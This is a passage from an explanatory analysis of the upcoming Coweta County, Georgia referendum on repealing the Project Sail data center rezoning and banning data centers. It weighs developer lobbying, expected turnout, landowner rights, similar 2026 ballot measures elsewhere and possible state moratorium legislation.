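- On 11 February, Prologis representatives met county staff, three months before the company made its role public. Leigh Ann Green, a local real estate agent working for Atlas, also attended, as did Mike Lash of CBRE, the real estate firm Atlas had hired as its broker.
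- The same month, Green met Fisher at a sports bar to discuss the project. She also asked county staff to speed up the rezoning, writing that Georgia Power and Prologis wanted this.
- On 3 June, Fisher emailed a draft of the ordinance to Project Sail representatives and invited them to contact him after reading it. The county released its first public draft on 6 June.
- On 7 July, Arthur "Skin" Edge IV sent the county detailed written recommendations for the ordinance "on behalf of the Project Sail team." Edge is one of Georgia's most influential lobbyists, and Atlas had hired him as an attorney.
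- On 29 July, Fisher met Atlas and Prologis representatives at a real estate attorney's office.
- In mid-November, Lash and another real estate agent, Craig Jackson, asked for changes at a commission meeting. Public records link both men to Project Sail, but neither mentioned the connection at the meeting.

Lash got at least two of the changes he wanted. The final ordinance raised the maximum height of a data center, including rooftop equipment, from 60 feet to 70, and let the buildings face smaller roads. The Board's April 2026 approval also places the environmental study after the rezoning, as Edge had proposed.

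Other developers lobbied too. DeSmog found that representatives of at least three data center projects tried to weaken parts of the draft that the county later removed, including clauses on environmental assessments, public hearings and rezoning. Steven Jones, a lawyer for a project called Pegasus, publicly asked for a height limit of 90 feet, but the final limit was 70.

Prologis said its conversations with the county "followed standard, transparent processes that are open to all stakeholders" and that it had hired no lobbyists in Coweta. This statement does not cover Edge, who worked for Atlas.

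County Administrator Michael Fouts denied that developers had written the rules. "Just because they sent emails in, doesn't mean they're the ones writing the ordinance," he told DeSmog. At the August 2025 hearing, he said staff had not filtered the feedback they received and had never met developers to seek their input on the draft. Fisher's email does not contradict this, because he is a commissioner, not a staff member. A county spokesperson acknowledged that Fisher appeared to have sent the initial draft to people outside the government.

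DeSmog covers climate change and the fossil fuel industry, and its articles on Coweta link data centers to carbon emissions. Its reporter has also covered the European gas lobby. That focus may have influenced which emails DeSmog emphasized, but the dates and requests come from county records.

The records support the complaint about access more strongly than the claim that developers controlled the result. A three-day head start on the draft mattered little in a process that lasted until December. Private meetings and undisclosed connections are more serious, because residents could not answer arguments they did not hear. But residents' objections also helped bring about the moratorium and then delayed the August vote on the ordinance, which still became one of the more comprehensive in Georgia.

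Unequal access is a good reason for stricter disclosure rules and some reason for voters to review the Board's decision, but it is a weaker argument for the particular ban on the ballot. The petitioners had to settle the ban's wording before they collected signatures, and the county held no public hearing on it. Neither lobbyists nor residents who wanted an exception for small data centers had a formal chance to change the text.

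### What commissioners can do that voters cannot

The Board had more time and information than most voters will have before the vote on 12 January. Before he moved to deny the rezoning, Chairman Bill McKenzie described 15 months of study, visits to data centers, and "hundreds, possibly thousands" of emails, texts and calls.

But McKenzie and Reidelbach voted opposite ways after similar research. The Board disagreed partly about how much tax revenue should count against the loss of a rural area. More study can improve the estimates on each side, but it cannot determine how much the revenue is worth to the people who would live with the campus.

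Commissioners can also bargain. The Board attached 17 conditions to the rezoning, while the ballot offers only yes or no, so a voter who would accept five buildings or a larger buffer can't choose that. In Yorkville, Illinois, Prologis agreed to pay the local schools $40 million up front if the city approved its data center, which the council did in March 2026. According to Fouts, Coweta's staff discuss economic agreements only after a rezoning is complete, so the county gives the developer what it most wants before those talks begin.

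A referendum can be combined with bargaining. In November 2026, voters in Grove City, Ohio, decided to require voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The measure also set enforceable standards for a project's effect on the community. Under a similar rule, officials could negotiate the terms and voters could accept or reject the finished agreement. Project Sail would exceed the land and power limits but, on its current forecast, not the water limit.

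A petition can also send a decision back to officials. After residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned against a data center ordinance they considered too weak, the city council repealed it in March 2026 instead of holding a referendum. Mayor Russell Whipple said the council could then pass a different ordinance. Coweta's commissioners could also write new rules after a yes vote, although they might have to wait 12 months under the constitution before allowing data centers again.

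### How many people will vote

A special election in January may draw only a small part of the electorate. Turnout was 17% in the Camden spaceport vote and 19% in the McIntosh zoning vote. These are the best Georgia comparisons because both were single-issue county elections forced by a home-rule petition. Turnout in Coweta's general elections was much higher, at just over 60% in 2022 and nearly 86% in 2024, according to The Citizen.

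The table applies these rates to Coweta's roughly 109,700 registered voters.

| Election | Turnout | Equivalent number of Coweta voters | Yes votes needed to win |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Camden, local sales tax, 2019 | 7% | 7,700 | 3,800 |
| Camden, spaceport land, 2022 | 17% | 18,600 | 9,300 |
| McIntosh, zoning, 2026 | 19% | 20,800 | 10,400 |
| Coweta, midterm, 2022 | 60% | 65,800 | 32,900 |
| Coweta, presidential election, 2024 | 86% | 94,300 | 47,200 |

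Turnout will probably be higher than in the Camden sales tax vote. The certified petition signers alone would bring it to about 10% if they all voted. Project Sail has been in the news for two years, and both sides have a great deal at stake. Still, midterm-level turnout would be surprising.

Low turnout matters most if one side is much more likely to vote. Suppose 45% of registered voters favor the measure and 55% oppose it. If 30% of supporters vote but only 15% of opponents do, turnout is about 22% and the measure passes with 62% of the vote, although most registered voters oppose it. Something like this could happen in Coweta, because neighbors of the site have a stronger reason to vote than people who would save some money on property tax.

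The objection has merit, but it applies to other local elections too. Fewer than 4,000 people voted in the June runoff for Bob Blackburn's seat on the Board. If 20,000 people vote in January, turnout will be higher than in many of the elections that decide who governs the county. Those who stay home will still have had a chance to vote, which nobody outside the Board had on the rezoning in April.

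### Putting a landowner's property to a vote

Atlas owns the Project Sail land and won its rezoning through the process the county required. At the April hearing, JC Witt of Prologis presented the plan and had time to answer the opponents. The county's rules gave commissioners 14 factors to weigh, none of which voters have to consider. A company also has no vote. An owner could reasonably worry that a majority will reject an unpopular project for reasons that would be refuted at a hearing.

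But zoning always lets other people limit what an owner may do. Majorities elect the Board, which also decides by majority vote, and its rules required Atlas to show that the change was good for the public. Repealing the rezoning would return the land to the limits it had when Atlas applied. The company can also campaign for a no vote, and it can go to court if it has a vested right.

The objection is more convincing against the ban. Some owners of Industrial land have never proposed a data center and have no dispute with their neighbors, yet they would lose a possible use of their property in an election mainly about someone else's project. The Board could also remove that use by amending the code, but state law would require it to hold a public hearing first.

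### How similar measures did elsewhere

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local contests on data centers on 3 November 2026, in 10 states, none of them Georgia. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of the contests, approving 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and defeating 13 measures that favored data centers. Nine of the 41 contests were non-binding. Bonatesta lists no measure that, like Coweta's, combined the repeal of one project's rezoning with a ban everywhere else.

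Wilmington, Ohio, is the closest match for the repeal. In March 2026 residents petitioned to reverse the city's decision to allow light industry on four rural residential parcels, where a developer planned a $6 billion data center, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In November the city asked voters to decide four measures that would have rezoned the land for industrial use. Roughly 80% rejected all four, according to Van Wert Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). The result blocked the rezoning those sites needed but did not ban data centers elsewhere in the city. Wilmington voters could also judge each parcel separately, and a no vote stopped the project, whereas in Coweta a yes vote would stop it.

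Coweta's proposed ban is most comparable to the five full bans that voters approved in November (three in Ohio, one in California and one in Florida) because it has no exception for small facilities. Another 12 places approved partial bans. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, prohibited only data centers that use more than 25 MW, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A campus like Project Sail would far exceed that limit, but a small data center in an industrial park could still be allowed.

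Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception, but its question was very different from Coweta's. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that voters rejected a new review process for large developments by 325 votes to 105. The process would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a project. It would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure because it also covered other businesses and would have been expensive for a small city. The headline's phrase "in favor of data centers" therefore overstates the result.

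The Harwood vote does suggest a risk for Coweta's petitioners. Residents who supported the review process said that a campaign against it played a major role in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Atlas and Prologis could afford a much larger campaign in Coweta than anyone would run in Harwood, a town with 430 voters.

The November results still make a yes vote in Coweta more likely than not. Of the 28 measures that asked voters to approve a restriction or express opposition, 27 passed, so having to vote yes to stop data centers did not deter many people. These measures passed on the day of a midterm election, which usually draws far more voters than a special election. This is evidence that restrictions can pass even when many people vote.

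However, the 41 places are a poor guide to the margin because they are not a random sample of the country. Campaigners put measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong. Support for a pause may also be wider than support for a ban. Trapnell reported that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. Coweta's ban has no end date, and voters who want to stop Project Sail also have to accept that ban, a choice Wilmington's voters did not face.

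Mandan, North Dakota, also scheduled a vote for December, before Coweta votes, on a measure to prohibit data centers. That measure is much closer to Coweta's question than Harwood's was.

### What the state could change

The state government could limit the effect of a local decision, whether commissioners or voters make it. *House Bill 1012*, proposed by Romman, Ridley and colleagues, would have stopped every Georgia city and county from issuing permits to build data centers until 1 March 2027. Permits issued before 1 July 2026 would have remained valid. The bill relied on a clause in Georgia's constitution that lets the legislature restrict land use to protect natural resources and the environment.

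Representative Ruwa Romman, a Democrat then running for governor, wanted to give officials time to write better rules and voters time to elect new members of the Public Service Commission. "We're not saying we don't want data centers, we're saying we want more time," she told The Atlanta Voice in January 2026. She said the Georgia Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill before meeting her.

The bill did not become law, and local governments have kept approving data centers. In November, Effingham County's commissioners approved a preliminary site plan for OpenAI's campus, Hansen reported. A new legislature takes office in January, so supporters of a pause would have to introduce another bill. That bill would need a later end date, because the pause in House Bill 1012 would have ended only seven weeks after the Coweta vote.

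Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms campaigned on pausing data center development, according to Hansen. That makes her more likely to sign a new bill, but she cannot enact a moratorium without the legislature, and Republicans kept control of the state Senate in November. Some of them may be open to a moratorium, since one of them, Senator Matt Brass, led the attempt to end the industry's sales tax exemption, but ending a tax break is a smaller step than stopping construction.

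If Coweta votes no, a statewide pause like Romman's could still keep Project Sail from getting building permits, though the land would stay Industrial. If Coweta votes yes, the same pause would extend a temporary halt to Newnan and the county's other cities, which the ban would not cover. The legislature could instead pass a law overriding local bans, but a governor who campaigned on a pause would have reason to veto it.
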